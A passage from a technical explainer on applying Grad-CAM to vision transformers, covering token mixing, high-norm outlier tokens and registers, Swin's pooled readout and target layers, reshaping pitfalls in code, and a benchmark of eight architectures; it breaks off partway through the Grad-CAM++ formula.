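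Mehri and colleagues also tried to repair the gradients, using a method called LibraGrad. One fault is that layer normalisation makes the products of a token's entries and their gradients sum to almost zero. To remove this effect, LibraGrad treats the normalisation's divisor as a constant during the backward pass. It also treats the attention weights as constants, so that gradients flow only through the values. Neither change affects the model's predictions.

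Over seven models, the repair raised GradCAM+'s average precision from 49.0 to 56.5. HiResCAM, which uses each token's own gradient directly, gained much more, from 48.5 to 65.1. On DeiT3-H, however, GradCAM+'s localisation score fell from 60.3 to 46.7 after the repair, although Mehri and colleagues call the improvement universal. Its deletion score on that model rose from 44.5 to 48.7, so the heatmaps became more faithful even though they matched the object less well.

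Even before the repair, GradCAM+ ranged from barely above chance on FlexiViT-L to 60.3 on DeiT3-H. Both models keep a flat grid throughout, so a flat grid alone can't explain a gap that large. The models differ in size and training, and the test doesn't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the readout.

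## Whether a patch token still describes its own patch

A heatmap made from patch tokens reliably shows location only if each token still describes its own patch. In ViT-B/16, the tokens exchange information 11 times before the last block, and each time a token can take in content from anywhere in the image. Wall and colleagues argue that repeated attention mixes the tokens, so deep tokens often lose the local structure that convolutional maps keep. A bright cell could then show evidence from another part of the image, even if the channel weights are exact.

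### How much attention mixes

The main argument that a patch token still describes its own patch is that attention adds to the token's old content, through a residual connection (or skip connection), rather than replacing it. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured the effect in language models. Judging by attention alone, 84–97% of a token's new content seemed to come from other tokens. When the analysis also counted residual connections and normalisation, that share fell to 16–19% on average. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout assumes a share of nearly half, so it may overstate the mixing.

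Even modest mixing adds up over many blocks. If each of 12 blocks replaced 16% of a token, only about 12% of the original (0.84 to the power of 12) would remain. The other 88% could come from 195 other patches, which would contribute less than half a percent each on average. A token's own patch can therefore still be its largest single source even when most of its content comes from elsewhere. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), which also studied language models, found similarly that 70% of tokens in the last two layers still had their own input as their largest contributor.

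Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found both effects in ViTs. In the highest layers, every attention head drew on the whole image. They also computed how strongly the token at the centre of the grid depended on each input pixel. The token's own patch stood out clearly when they included the residual connection, but much less in the output of attention alone.

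Convolutional networks also mix information across positions, so they differ from vision transformers in degree. In ResNet-50, each cell of the last feature map is connected to a square more than 400 pixels wide, which is larger than the 224-pixel image. Pixels near the middle of that square affect the cell most, so the cell still corresponds to a region of the image, but only approximately.

### Matching final tokens to input patches

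Raghu and colleagues measured the match with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They took the final token at one position and the raw pixels of a patch, and tested over thousands of images whether images with similar tokens also had similar patches. If *X* has one row per image with the token's entries, *Y* has one row per image with the patch's pixels, and every column averages zero, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\;\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

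When the token and the patch are each described by one number per image, CKA here is the squared correlation between them. Suppose that over four images patch 57 has brightness 1, 1, −1, −1 and patch 12 has brightness 1, −1, 1, −1. A token with the values 3, 3, −3, −3 has a CKA of 1 with patch 57 and 0 with patch 12.

In ViTs with a class token, final tokens from the interior of the image matched their own patches best, while tokens at the edge also matched other edge patches. The final cells of a ResNet matched a broad area about equally well. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT with a pooled readout, changing only the readout and the initial learning rate, its final tokens matched their own patches much less clearly.

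They also trained classifiers on single tokens, with ten images per class. Patch tokens from the ViT with a class token did poorly. In the pooled ViT, a single token did about as well as the average of all the tokens, which suggests that they all contained similar, global content.

These results complicate the case for pooling, because although a pooled readout lets Grad-CAM divide the score exactly among the final tokens, a token's share may have come from other patches. Suppose a dog patch holds evidence of 2 and a grass patch holds 0, and attention mixes the tokens until each holds 1. Pooling gives a score of 1, half from each token. Grad-CAM correctly shows two equally bright cells, although all the evidence came from the dog patch. With less mixing, the tokens might hold 1.6 and 0.4, and the dog cell would be four times as bright as the grass cell.

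Grad-CAM can still work when tokens match their patches weakly. The ResNet's cells also matched their patches weakly, and Grad-CAM locates objects well on ResNets. CKA compares tokens with raw pixels, so a token that represents a dog's ear regardless of colour or lighting may score low even if all its information came from its own patch. Raghu and colleagues changed little besides the readout, but they didn't make Grad-CAM heatmaps, so the readout's effect on the heatmaps remains unknown.

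Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, traced the loss of position to the last layer of a ViT-B/16 with a class token by mapping where single channels were active. One channel in the fifth layer responded to gravel and was active around a lizard but not on it. Channels kept this kind of local pattern in every layer except the last, where activity was fairly uniform across the image.

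They also applied the model's classifier to single patch tokens from the last layer, without further training. The classifier was right 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% for the class token. Most final tokens, including those from the background, therefore contained enough information to identify the object. Raghu and colleagues got poor results from single tokens, but they tested a different model and trained new classifiers on few images.

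According to Ghiasi and colleagues, tokens are still local at the first normalisation of the last block, which is another reason to use that layer as the target for Grad-CAM. A heatmap made from the block's output uses tokens that the block has already mixed.

### Outlier tokens

Some tokens stop describing their own patch much earlier. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, a flat transformer that learns from images without labels. In its largest version, about 2% of the final patch tokens had roughly ten times the usual norm (the length of the vector). These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, mostly in uniform background and more often near the image's border. The team trained simple linear models on single tokens to find out what the outliers contained.

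| Test | Ordinary patch tokens | Outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Reconstruction of the patch's pixels, error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% |

Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. An outlier token from a patch of empty sky could therefore be used to identify an aircraft elsewhere in the picture.

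Such a token can leave an object almost black in a heatmap. Before the ReLU, a cell's value in Grad-CAM is the dot product of its token and the channel weights. If a token is ten times as long as an object's token and twice as well aligned with the weights, its cell scores 40 when the object's cell scores 2. Rescaling the map to a maximum of 1 then reduces the object's value to 0.05. The made-up map below has 196 cells. The object covers 20 of them, which each score 2, and the background is zero apart from any outliers.

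| | No outliers | Four outliers of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Object's brightness after rescaling | 1 | 0.05 |
| Pointing Game | Hit | Miss |
| Energy-Based Pointing Game | 1 | 0.2 |
| Patches that deletion removes before reaching the object | 0 | 4 |

Both localisation scores drop sharply. Deletion AUC would hardly change, because it depends only on how the patches are ranked, and four patches are 2% of the image. Clipping the brightest values would make the object visible again but leave the four false spots. An outlier with a negative score does no harm, because the ReLU sets it to zero.

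The bright spots may correctly mark tokens whose information the model uses, but they mark the wrong patches, because that information came from elsewhere in the image.

Among DINOv2 models, Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest sizes, but they also found them in "Base" models trained with labels or captions. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found them in still smaller models and in two hierarchical transformers, Swin and PVT. Swin's high-norm tokens formed clusters that followed the image's content, and in a small Swin they reconstructed their patches slightly better than ordinary tokens did. In these tests, the team defined outliers as the top 2% of norms in each model, so every model had some. Still, a high norm evidently doesn't always mean that a token no longer describes its patch.

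### What normalisation cures

Grad-CAM is especially vulnerable to outlier tokens when the target layer comes before normalisation. The gradient at an unnormalised token shrinks as the token's norm grows, so, other things being equal, an outlier has little influence on the channel weights. Ordinary patches mostly determine the weights, which then multiply the outlier's huge activations.

The usual recipe normalises tokens first, which largely removes the difference in length. Any remaining difference depends on the token's direction. Suppose an outlier has one entry of 100 and its other 767 entries vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Layer normalisation reduces the 100 to about 27 and shrinks the others to about a quarter of their size. The large entry can still dominate the heatmap if the learned scale for that channel is 1, but a scale of 0.01 reduces it to 0.27, and the patch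 may even look dim.

The second case seems closer to what happens in practice. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that in the largest DINOv2 model, normalisation strongly reduced the extreme entries of high-norm tokens before attention. But normalisation can't restore the patch's own content, so a cell of normal brightness may still describe the whole image.

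It also doesn't fix heatmaps made from attention weights, because the class token often attends strongly to outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright spots in DINOv2-L's attention maps even where token norms were normal. Grad-CAM on patch tokens largely averages out each patch's attention weight, which protects it from these spots.

Outliers can also affect whole channels. *DINOv3* (2025), on the successor to DINOv2, describes channels in a 7-billion-parameter model that have very high values in every patch of every image. In an unnormalised map, such a channel could add about 40 to every cell, so an object at 2 and a background at 0.5 would become 42 and 40.5, which are hard to tell apart. The final normalisation suppresses these channels, but its learned settings may not suit earlier layers, for which the paper recommends batch normalisation.

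### Registers and repairs without retraining

Darcet and colleagues addressed this by training models with registers, extra learned tokens that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. One register removed the visible artefacts, though they usually used four. On PASCAL VOC 2007, registers raised the success rate of LOST, a method that finds objects without labels, from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2. With OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

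Registers don't make the ordinary tokens more local. A linear model recovered their positions 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with them. Grad-CAM users have to remove the registers and the class token before they rebuild the grid.

A clean map can also leave out most of the computation. Lappe and Giese restricted the class token in DINOv2's last attention step to attend only to the patches. This barely changed the step's output in the small and base models, but changed it a lot in the large and giant models, where the class token relied heavily on the registers. For one image, the giant model's attention map looked clean, but the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the layer's full output, so the two were practically unrelated. A Grad-CAM heatmap at this layer shows only the patches, so it would also miss what the registers contribute.

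This problem seems smaller for ViT-B/16. Ghiasi and colleagues kept its class token separate from the patch tokens until the last block, and the model still classified 78.61% of images correctly. The last attention step can therefore give the class token most of the information the classifier needs.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that existing models can also be repaired. They traced the outliers in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer's MLP. They then added an empty token to the input, copied each neuron's highest activation to it, and set that neuron's activation to zero on all other tokens. The outliers moved to the new token, and accuracy stayed at 71.3% without further training. Switching the neurons off entirely lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on having the outliers' information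 stored somewhere. On DINOv2, the repair worked about as well as trained registers.

*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds registers to an already trained model by self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own outputs. This takes some training but no labels. Neither repair guarantees a better Grad-CAM heatmap, especially if the target layer already follows a normalisation.

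### When tokens of normal length lose their patch

Tokens can also lose local detail without becoming outliers. *Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) examined faces in a 24-block DINOv3. Tokens from different parts of the face were clearly distinct at block 18, but had lost much of that separation by block 24. The analysis scaled all tokens to the same length, so differences in norm can't explain the loss.

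DINOv3's training includes Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that this alone doesn't preserve each patch's appearance. One variant made appearance easier to recover from the deep layers of a ViT-L but had small and mixed effects in a ViT-B.

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that high norms are only a symptom. They compared each final patch token with the class token by cosine similarity, which ignores norm, and counted how often the most similar patch lay on the object. It did in 42.7% of images for a ViT and 68.4% for a ResNet, where they used pooled features in place of a class token. Adding registers removed the ViT's high norms, but its score was still only 41.5%.

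The most similar patches were often background that the model didn't need. Covering more than half of the image, starting with those patches, barely affected accuracy. Shi and colleagues conclude that information about the object spreads into the background during training, because the labels apply to the whole image and attention can reach all of it.

In a test of finding objects with a ViT-B/32, replacing an attention-based readout with plain averaging hardly helped, raising the success rate from 14.1% to 15.3%. The rate rose to 32.1% when the readout averaged, for each channel, only the 7 of 49 patches with the most stable values.

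These tests don't use Grad-CAM, and they use tokens from after the last attention step. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM with the earlier target layer puts nearly as much of its intensity on the object as it does on ResNet-50, so its heatmaps may not share the background bias.

Limiting attention helped more than averaging did. Shi and colleagues trained a small ViT whose tokens could attend only within local windows. The most similar patch lay on the object in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, though classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Unlike Swin, which also uses local windows, this model had no hierarchy, so the improvement came from the windows alone.

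## Swin: a transformer whose final map is pooled

Swin averages its last feature map and applies one linear layer, as ResNet does. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore exact on that map, as they are on a flat transformer with the same readout. The hierarchy instead affects how coarse the heatmap is and how far information can travel between cells before the pooling.

### How Swin builds its maps

Swin starts with much smaller patches than ViT-B/16. Liu and colleagues cut a 224 × 224 image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels, which gives 56 rows of 56 tokens, or 3,136 in all. Each patch holds 48 numbers, which a linear layer turns into a vector. The vector has 96 entries in Swin-T, the smallest version, and 128 in the larger Swin-B.

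Swin divides the grid into 64 windows of 7 by 7 tokens, and each token attends only to the 49 tokens in its own window. Each head therefore needs about 154,000 attention weights, compared with about 9.8 million if every token attended to the whole grid.

Every second block shifts the windows three tokens across and three down, because with fixed windows, neighbouring tokens on opposite sides of a border could never exchange information within a stage. Columns 7 and 8, for example, are in different windows in one block and the same window in the next. Without the shift, Swin-T's ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.2%.

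Swin also treats position differently from ViT. It adds no position embeddings to the tokens. Instead, each head adds a learned number to every attention score before the softmax:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + B\right)$$

Each entry of *B* depends only on the row and column offset between the two tokens, and a 7 × 7 window has 13 × 13 = 169 possible offsets. Every window uses the same values, much as a convolution applies the same filter everywhere.

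Between stages, Swin merges patches. It joins the vectors of each 2 by 2 group into one vector four times as long, and a linear layer then halves that length. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.swin_transformer* also normalises the joined vector before the linear layer. Each merging step halves the grid in both directions and doubles the number of channels. For Swin-T, the stages look like this:

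| Stage | Grid | Pixels per cell | Channels | Blocks | Windows | Widest area a cell can depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 | 96 | 2 | 64 | 56 × 56 pixels |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | 192 | 2 | 16 | 168 × 168 pixels |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 384 | 6 | 4 | Whole image |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 | 768 | 2 | 1 | Whole image |

The window layout determines the values in the last column. In the second block of stage 1, a token attends to a shifted window that overlaps two ordinary windows in each direction, so the token can receive information from 14 by 14 patches, or 56 by 56 pixels. In stage 3, information can cross the whole grid within three blocks.

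With a 224-pixel input, one window covers all 49 cells in stage 4, so attention there is global, as in ViT. The windows therefore don't guarantee that a final cell describes its own 32-pixel square.

On larger images, attention in the last stage can become local again. A 448-pixel image, for example, has a final grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is divided into four windows of 7 by 7.

### Why the last map divides the score exactly

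Liu and colleagues classify by averaging the last stage's output and applying a linear classifier, which they found as accurate as adding a class token. The Swin code in Towhee, an open-source machine learning library, has the same readout. It applies the last normalisation to each of the 49 tokens, then averages them over all positions and passes the average to the linear layer.

With this readout, Grad-CAM equals CAM, so if the target layer is the last normalisation, the heatmap's 49 cells before the ReLU add up to the class score minus the bias.

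The shares are slightly harder to interpret than on ResNet. ResNet's last map comes out of a ReLU, so it has no negative activations, while Swin's normalised tokens have many. A cell in Swin's map can therefore be bright because a channel that counts against the class has a negative value there.

The last normalisation also adds a learned offset to each channel, which contributes the same amount to the score from every cell, whatever the image shows. If this amount is 0.05, and the rest of the calculation gives 0.15 for a cell on the object and −0.02 for a cell in the background, the map shows 0.20 and 0.03, so the background is faintly lit even though its content counted against the class.

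### Earlier target layers in the last stage

Published recipes for Swin use different target layers. pytorch-grad-cam's *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* and MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization* use the last normalisation layer. pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction* and the package's description page, grad-cam's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, list the first normalisation layer inside the last block.

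| Target layer | Name in code | Heatmap before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Last normalisation | `model.swin.layernorm` (Hugging Face), `backbone.norm3` (MMPretrain) | Exact shares of the score |
| Output of the last block | `model.layers[-1].blocks[-1]` | Approximate, with long vectors too bright |
| First normalisation in the last block | `model.layers[-1].blocks[-1].norm1` | Covers only what passes through the last attention step |

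The output of the last block still passes through a final normalisation before pooling. This normalisation divides each cell's vector by that vector's own standard deviation. If two of the 49 vectors point in the same direction but one is four times as long, the normalisation makes them equal, so they contribute equally to the score. But if Grad-CAM uses the vectors from before the normalisation, the cell with the longer vector is four times as bright as the other, provided the two cells are bright at all.

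An, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Insect recognition based on complementary features from multiple views*, describe this target for both Swin and ViT. They add a "Patch Transformation Layer", which rearranges the last block's output into a grid. This gives an approximate heatmap on Swin, but the heatmap should be blank on a ViT that classifies from its class token. An and colleagues did get heatmaps from their ViT, so their code may have differed from the description. They used the heatmaps to select which parts of each picture to pass to a further classifier, so errors in the heatmaps could also affect the classification.

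The usual target for ViT is the first normalisation inside the last block, which avoids the zero gradient. Swin doesn't need this precaution, because all 49 final tokens enter the average and so have a gradient. Using the same target in Swin has two disadvantages.

One is that, as on ViT, the map leaves out the part of the score that bypasses the attention step through the residual connection.

The other is that Grad-CAM's averaging removes information about attention, as it does on ViT. Take a simplified block with one head and fixed attention weights, and treat everything after the attention step as linear. Let $e_i$ be the class evidence in cell *i*, and $s_i$ the total attention that the cell receives from all 49 cells. Apart from a common factor of 1/49, the results are:

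$$\text{contribution: } s_i\,e_i \qquad\qquad \text{Grad-CAM: } \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i)$$

Each cell distributes attention weights that sum to 1, so the totals $s_i$ average 1, and Grad-CAM replaces every total with that average. Suppose two cells have evidence of 1 and 3 and receive total attention of 1.6 and 0.4. They contribute 1.6 and 1.2, but Grad-CAM shows 1 and 3. The error may be smaller than on ViT, because each total combines attention from 49 cells rather than a single class token, but that depends on the model.

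### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

Writers who call Swin hierarchical may mean any of three independent properties: its resolution decreases in stages, its attention stays inside windows, or its classifier pools a spatial map. *What Makes for Hierarchical Vision Transformer?* (2021) treats the stages, the windows and the links between windows as separate parts of the design, and notes that most of Swin's successors changed only the links.

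Networks that combine the properties differently show which one makes Grad-CAM exact:

| Network | Resolution decreases | Each layer has limited reach | Pooling and one linear layer | Exact on the last map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swin | Yes | Yes, except in the last stage | Yes | Yes |
| ViT-B/16 with a class token | No | No | No | No |
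| ViT-B/16 with pooled, normalised patch tokens | No | No | Yes | Yes |

VGG-16's hierarchy doesn't make its heatmap exact, and the pooled ViT has an exact heatmap without a hierarchy. Swin could also have classified from a class token while keeping its stages and windows. Liu and colleagues found that this made no difference to accuracy, but Grad-CAM on the last map would then have had the same zero-gradient problem as on ViT-B/16.

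Swin's stages still determine how many cells the heatmap has, and its windows limit how far evidence can move in the early layers. A Swin heatmap can therefore look better or worse than a ViT heatmap for reasons unrelated to how exact its Grad-CAM weights are.

### Applying Grad-CAM in code

The simplest rule for choosing the target layer, from pytorch-grad-cam's recipes, is to use the last layer before pooling. In Swin, this is the final normalisation layer.

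Grad-CAM software usually expects an array with the channels first, followed by rows and columns, but many versions of Swin output a list of 49 tokens with the channels last. For these versions, the next step is to arrange the tokens into a 7 by 7 grid and then move the channels to the front.

Reshaping the list directly into the desired dimensions, without moving the channels, scrambles the map but raises no error. Suppose there are four cells and two channels, with tokens (1, 10), (2, 20), (3, 30) and (4, 40).

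| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| Direct reshape | 1, 10, 2, 20 | 3, 30, 4, 40 |

The layout also depends on the library. Since 2023, timm has returned most Swin feature maps with separate dimensions for rows and columns, followed by the channels, while its `swinv2_cr` models put the channels first. PyTorch's Swin code also keeps the channels last during attention. A reshape function written for the list of 49 tokens stops with an error on timm's layout because it uses the third dimension, which is 7 there, as the number of channels.

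Leaving out the reordering is worse, because the software may treat the seven rows as channels. For Swin-T, it would produce a map 7 cells high and 768 wide and resize it to fit the image.

Several other mistakes are common or easy to make:

- **Removing a class token.** Swin has none. A function copied from ViT deletes a real patch, and the 48 tokens that remain can't fill a 7 by 7 grid.
- **Assuming a 7 by 7 grid.** Swin's last grid has one cell per 32 pixels in each direction. An image 640 pixels wide and 480 high gives 20 columns and 15 rows. Swapping the two numbers still uses all 300 tokens, so the code runs and scrambles the map.
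- **Passing the wrong kind of output.** Hugging Face models return an object that contains the class scores, while pytorch-grad-cam expects the scores themselves. The recipes include a short wrapper that extracts them.
- **Forgetting that the tokens are flattened.** In MMPretrain, the user has to set the option `--vit-like` for Swin, although Swin isn't flat in the sense that ViT is.

Comparing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM is a useful check. At Swin's last normalisation, every cell of a channel has the same gradient, so the two methods must produce identical maps. If the maps differ, the target layer is probably wrong, the channels are out of order, or the classifier isn't a single linear layer after pooling. The check doesn't detect swapped rows and columns, because the gradients stay equal within each channel. A test image with one object near a corner usually reveals that mistake.

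### What merging costs

At 224 pixels, the software has to enlarge Swin's final heatmap 32 times in each direction. Square blocks often remain visible after the enlargement.

Nishankar and colleagues found that the edges of these blocks coincide with the cells of the 7 by 7 grid, which suggests that the blocks come from the grid rather than from Swin's windows. PVT-v2 and MaxViT, two other transformers with a 7 by 7 final map, have no shifted windows and show similar or stronger blocks. Grad-CAM++ also produces the blocks, because it starts from the same map and enlarges it in the same way.

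A map this coarse can't trace an outline, and the problem is worst for small objects. Suppose a 16 by 16 pixel object sits at the centre of one of Swin's cells, and the heatmap correctly highlights only that cell. Interpolation spreads the highlight into neighbouring cells, so only about 19% of the heatmap's total value falls on the object. On ViT-B/16, an object of the same size can fill a cell exactly, and the share is about 56%. The Energy-Based Pointing Game therefore gives Swin a much lower score, even though both heatmaps highlight the right cell.

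Small images make the problem worse. For a 64 by 64 pixel image, the grids have 16, 8, 4 and then 2 cells a side, so the final map has four cells and can only show which quarter of the image mattered. Enlarging the image to 224 by 224 before classification restores the 7 by 7 grid, in which each cell covers about 9 by 9 of the original pixels. However, enlarging adds no detail to the image, and the classifier must be able to handle enlarged images.

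### Taking an earlier stage

The map at the end of stage 3 is 14 by 14, as fine as that of ViT-B/16, and the maps from earlier stages are 28 by 28 and 56 by 56. The earliest maps are also more local, since a cell at the end of stage 1 contains information from a region at most 56 pixels wide. A user has to check the map's size, because some versions of the code merge patches at the end of a stage and others at the start of the next.

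Grad-CAM is no longer exact when applied before a merging layer. The merging layer has separate weights for the four positions in each 2 by 2 group, so the gradients at those positions can differ even if nothing else in the network treats them differently. Suppose one channel has activations of 2, 1, 1 and 1 in such a group, and the merging layer multiplies them by 3, −1, −1 and −1. Ignoring the normalisation, the group contributes 6 − 3 = 3. The average weight is zero, so Grad-CAM shows no contribution.

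VGG's fully connected layers cause the same problem on a larger scale. HiResCAM would give 6, −1, −1 and −1 here, which add up to the right total. But it wouldn't be exact on a real Swin, because the later blocks contain attention, normalisation and other nonlinear steps.

Earlier maps may also be less specific to the class, as Selvaraju and colleagues found on ResNet. The grad-cam package includes LayerCAM and RefineCAM for this situation. LayerCAM weights each position by its own positive gradient, and the package's description recommends it especially for lower layers. RefineCAM combines heatmaps from several layers to get a sharper one. The package can also average the maps from a list of target layers, but averaging Swin's exact final map with an earlier one makes the result inexact.

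Using larger images gives Swin's last map more cells and keeps the exact weights. At 384 pixels, the map has 12 by 12 cells, so each covers about a third as much of the picture as at 224 pixels. Liu and colleagues also raised Swin-B's accuracy from 83.3% to 84.5% by training it further at 384 pixels, though at that size it processed only 85 images per second instead of 278. Another way to get more cells and keep the exact weights is to remove the last stage, pool the 14 by 14 map and retrain, much as Zhou and colleagues did with GoogLeNet. Grad-CAM then explains a different classifier, which may be less accurate than the original.

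## Eight architectures on the same 1,000 images

Nishankar and colleagues published the most controlled comparison so far in August 2026. They applied 13 heatmap methods to eight pretrained models, using the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. Grad-CAM located objects slightly better on the flat ViT-B/16 than on the hierarchical Swin-B. It did worst on EfficientViT, which is also hierarchical.

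### The models and their target layers

The eight models exchange information between distant parts of the image in different ways:

| Model | How information travels |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Many small convolutions |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention among all patches |
| Swin-B | Attention within shifted windows |
| PVT-v2-B2 | Attention from every cell to a coarser copy of the grid |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks, then across a sparse grid that spans the image |
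| MobileViT-v2 | Convolutions mixed with transformer layers |
| EfficientViT-B1 and B2 | Convolutions and linear attention, a cheaper replacement for softmax attention |

All eight models are public and come from the timm library. The images were 224 pixels wide, and each heatmap explained the class the model predicted. For seven models, Nishankar and colleagues used the last feature map as Grad-CAM's target layer. For ViT-B/16, they used the usual alternative, the first normalisation layer in the last block. They didn't try other layers to improve any model's scores.

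ViT-B/16 is the only flat architecture, the only one that classifies from a class token, and the only one whose heatmap comes from before an attention step. Grad-CAM is also exact on ResNet-50 and Swin-B but not on ViT-B/16. If ViT-B/16 had scored badly, any of these differences could have been the cause.

### Localisation

ViT-B/16 scored well on both localisation measures:

| Model | Pointing Game | Energy-Based Pointing Game |
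|---|---|---|
| Random point or map | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

Grad-CAM gets a perfect Pointing Game score on Swin-B, but a perfect score is easy to get here. The target is a bounding box around the object, and the average box fills 59% of the image, more than three times the area of the object. Most boxes are also near the centre, so a compact heatmap that peaks near the middle will usually score a hit, even if the peak is on the background beside the object. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that could run scored 0.92 or more, so the measure hardly separates them.

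The Energy-Based Pointing Game has no such ceiling in practice, because it counts all of the heatmap's intensity and uses the object's exact outline. Swin-B's score drops from 1.00 to 0.51, so about half of the intensity is outside the object. No method scored above 0.60 on any model. VarGrad, which adds noise to the image and maps how much the pixel gradients vary, tied with Grad-CAM on two models and beat it on three.

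Scoring the Pointing Game against outlines also makes it harder. *Playing the Network Backward* does this on another part of ImageNet-S, and plain gradients for ViT-B/16 score 0.36, compared with 0.65 against Nishankar and colleagues' boxes. That paper also averages every heatmap over cells of 16 by 16 pixels to compare fine and coarse maps fairly, which brings the leading methods' scores closer together. AttnLRP is among the highest-scoring methods on ViT-B/16, where it trailed Grad-CAM by 0.83 to 0.93 when scored against boxes. Grad-CAM is among the highest-scoring methods on ResNet-50.

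Some of the benchmark's Pointing Game scores may also come from fewer than 1,000 images. All 33 scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, such as 0.84 and 0.88. Fifty images would always produce this pattern, because each is worth 0.02, but 1,000 images almost never would. If PVT-v2's 0.84 comes from 50 images, its margin of error is about 0.10. The Energy-Based scores show no such pattern, which is another reason to rely on them.

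### Why ViT-B/16 came out ahead of Swin-B

ViT-B/16's lead of 0.05 on the Energy-Based measure could come entirely from its finer grid. Suppose an object is a square 96 pixels wide, covering 18% of the image (the average in this set), and exactly fills 3 by 3 cells of Swin's grid and 6 by 6 cells of ViT's. An ideal heatmap would light only those cells, but enlarging it to the size of the image blurs its edges. This would leave 84% of the intensity on the object for Swin and 92% for ViT.

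However, grid size can't be the main influence on these scores. ResNet-50, MaxViT-S, EfficientViT-B2 and Swin-B all have a 7 by 7 map, but ResNet-50 and MaxViT-S scored higher than ViT-B/16, and EfficientViT-B2 scored less than half as much as MaxViT-S.

These results contradict the claim that Grad-CAM fails on flat patch grids, at least for localisation. They don't show that the ViT heatmap explains the model's decision better. Each cell of Swin-B's map is an exact share of the class score, yet less of the map falls on the object. Swin-B may use more of the background, or attention may have moved information about the object into cells outside its outline.

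### Stability under small changes

A heatmap is hard to trust if it changes a lot when the image barely changes. Nishankar and colleagues measured this with Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in the heatmap across three slightly altered copies of each image, so lower scores are better. They repeated the test on 100 images with their own short implementation of Grad-CAM in place of pytorch-grad-cam.

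| Model | Main run, average | Second implementation, average | Second implementation, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.94 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Swin-B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.89 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 1.70 | 1.48 | 0.86 |

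In the main run, Grad-CAM looks almost ten times less stable on ViT-B/16 than on Swin-B. In the second implementation, the difference nearly disappears, and ViT-B/16 is slightly more stable than ResNet-50. The other models' scores change much less between the two.

Nishankar and colleagues attribute the change to the software and the choice of target layer, but they describe the same target layer for both runs. The cause may be a detail such as the handling of the class token. A few extreme images could also have raised the average in the main run, for which they don't report a median. Until someone finds the cause, the 1.94 is poor evidence that flat grids make Grad-CAM unstable. EfficientViT was unstable in both implementations.

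Stability has little value by itself. Attention rollout had the best stability score on ViT-B/16, 0.09, because its maps are nearly flat and leave little to change. Its Pointing Game score was 0.64, about what a random point gets.

### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, changed how Grad-CAM weights its channels. They wanted better localisation in convolutional networks, particularly in pictures with several objects of the same class. Grad-CAM++ still gives each channel one weight, but it computes the weight from positive gradients only and lets some positions count more than others:

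$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,\,j}\alpha_{ij}^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

The factors come from second and third derivatives:

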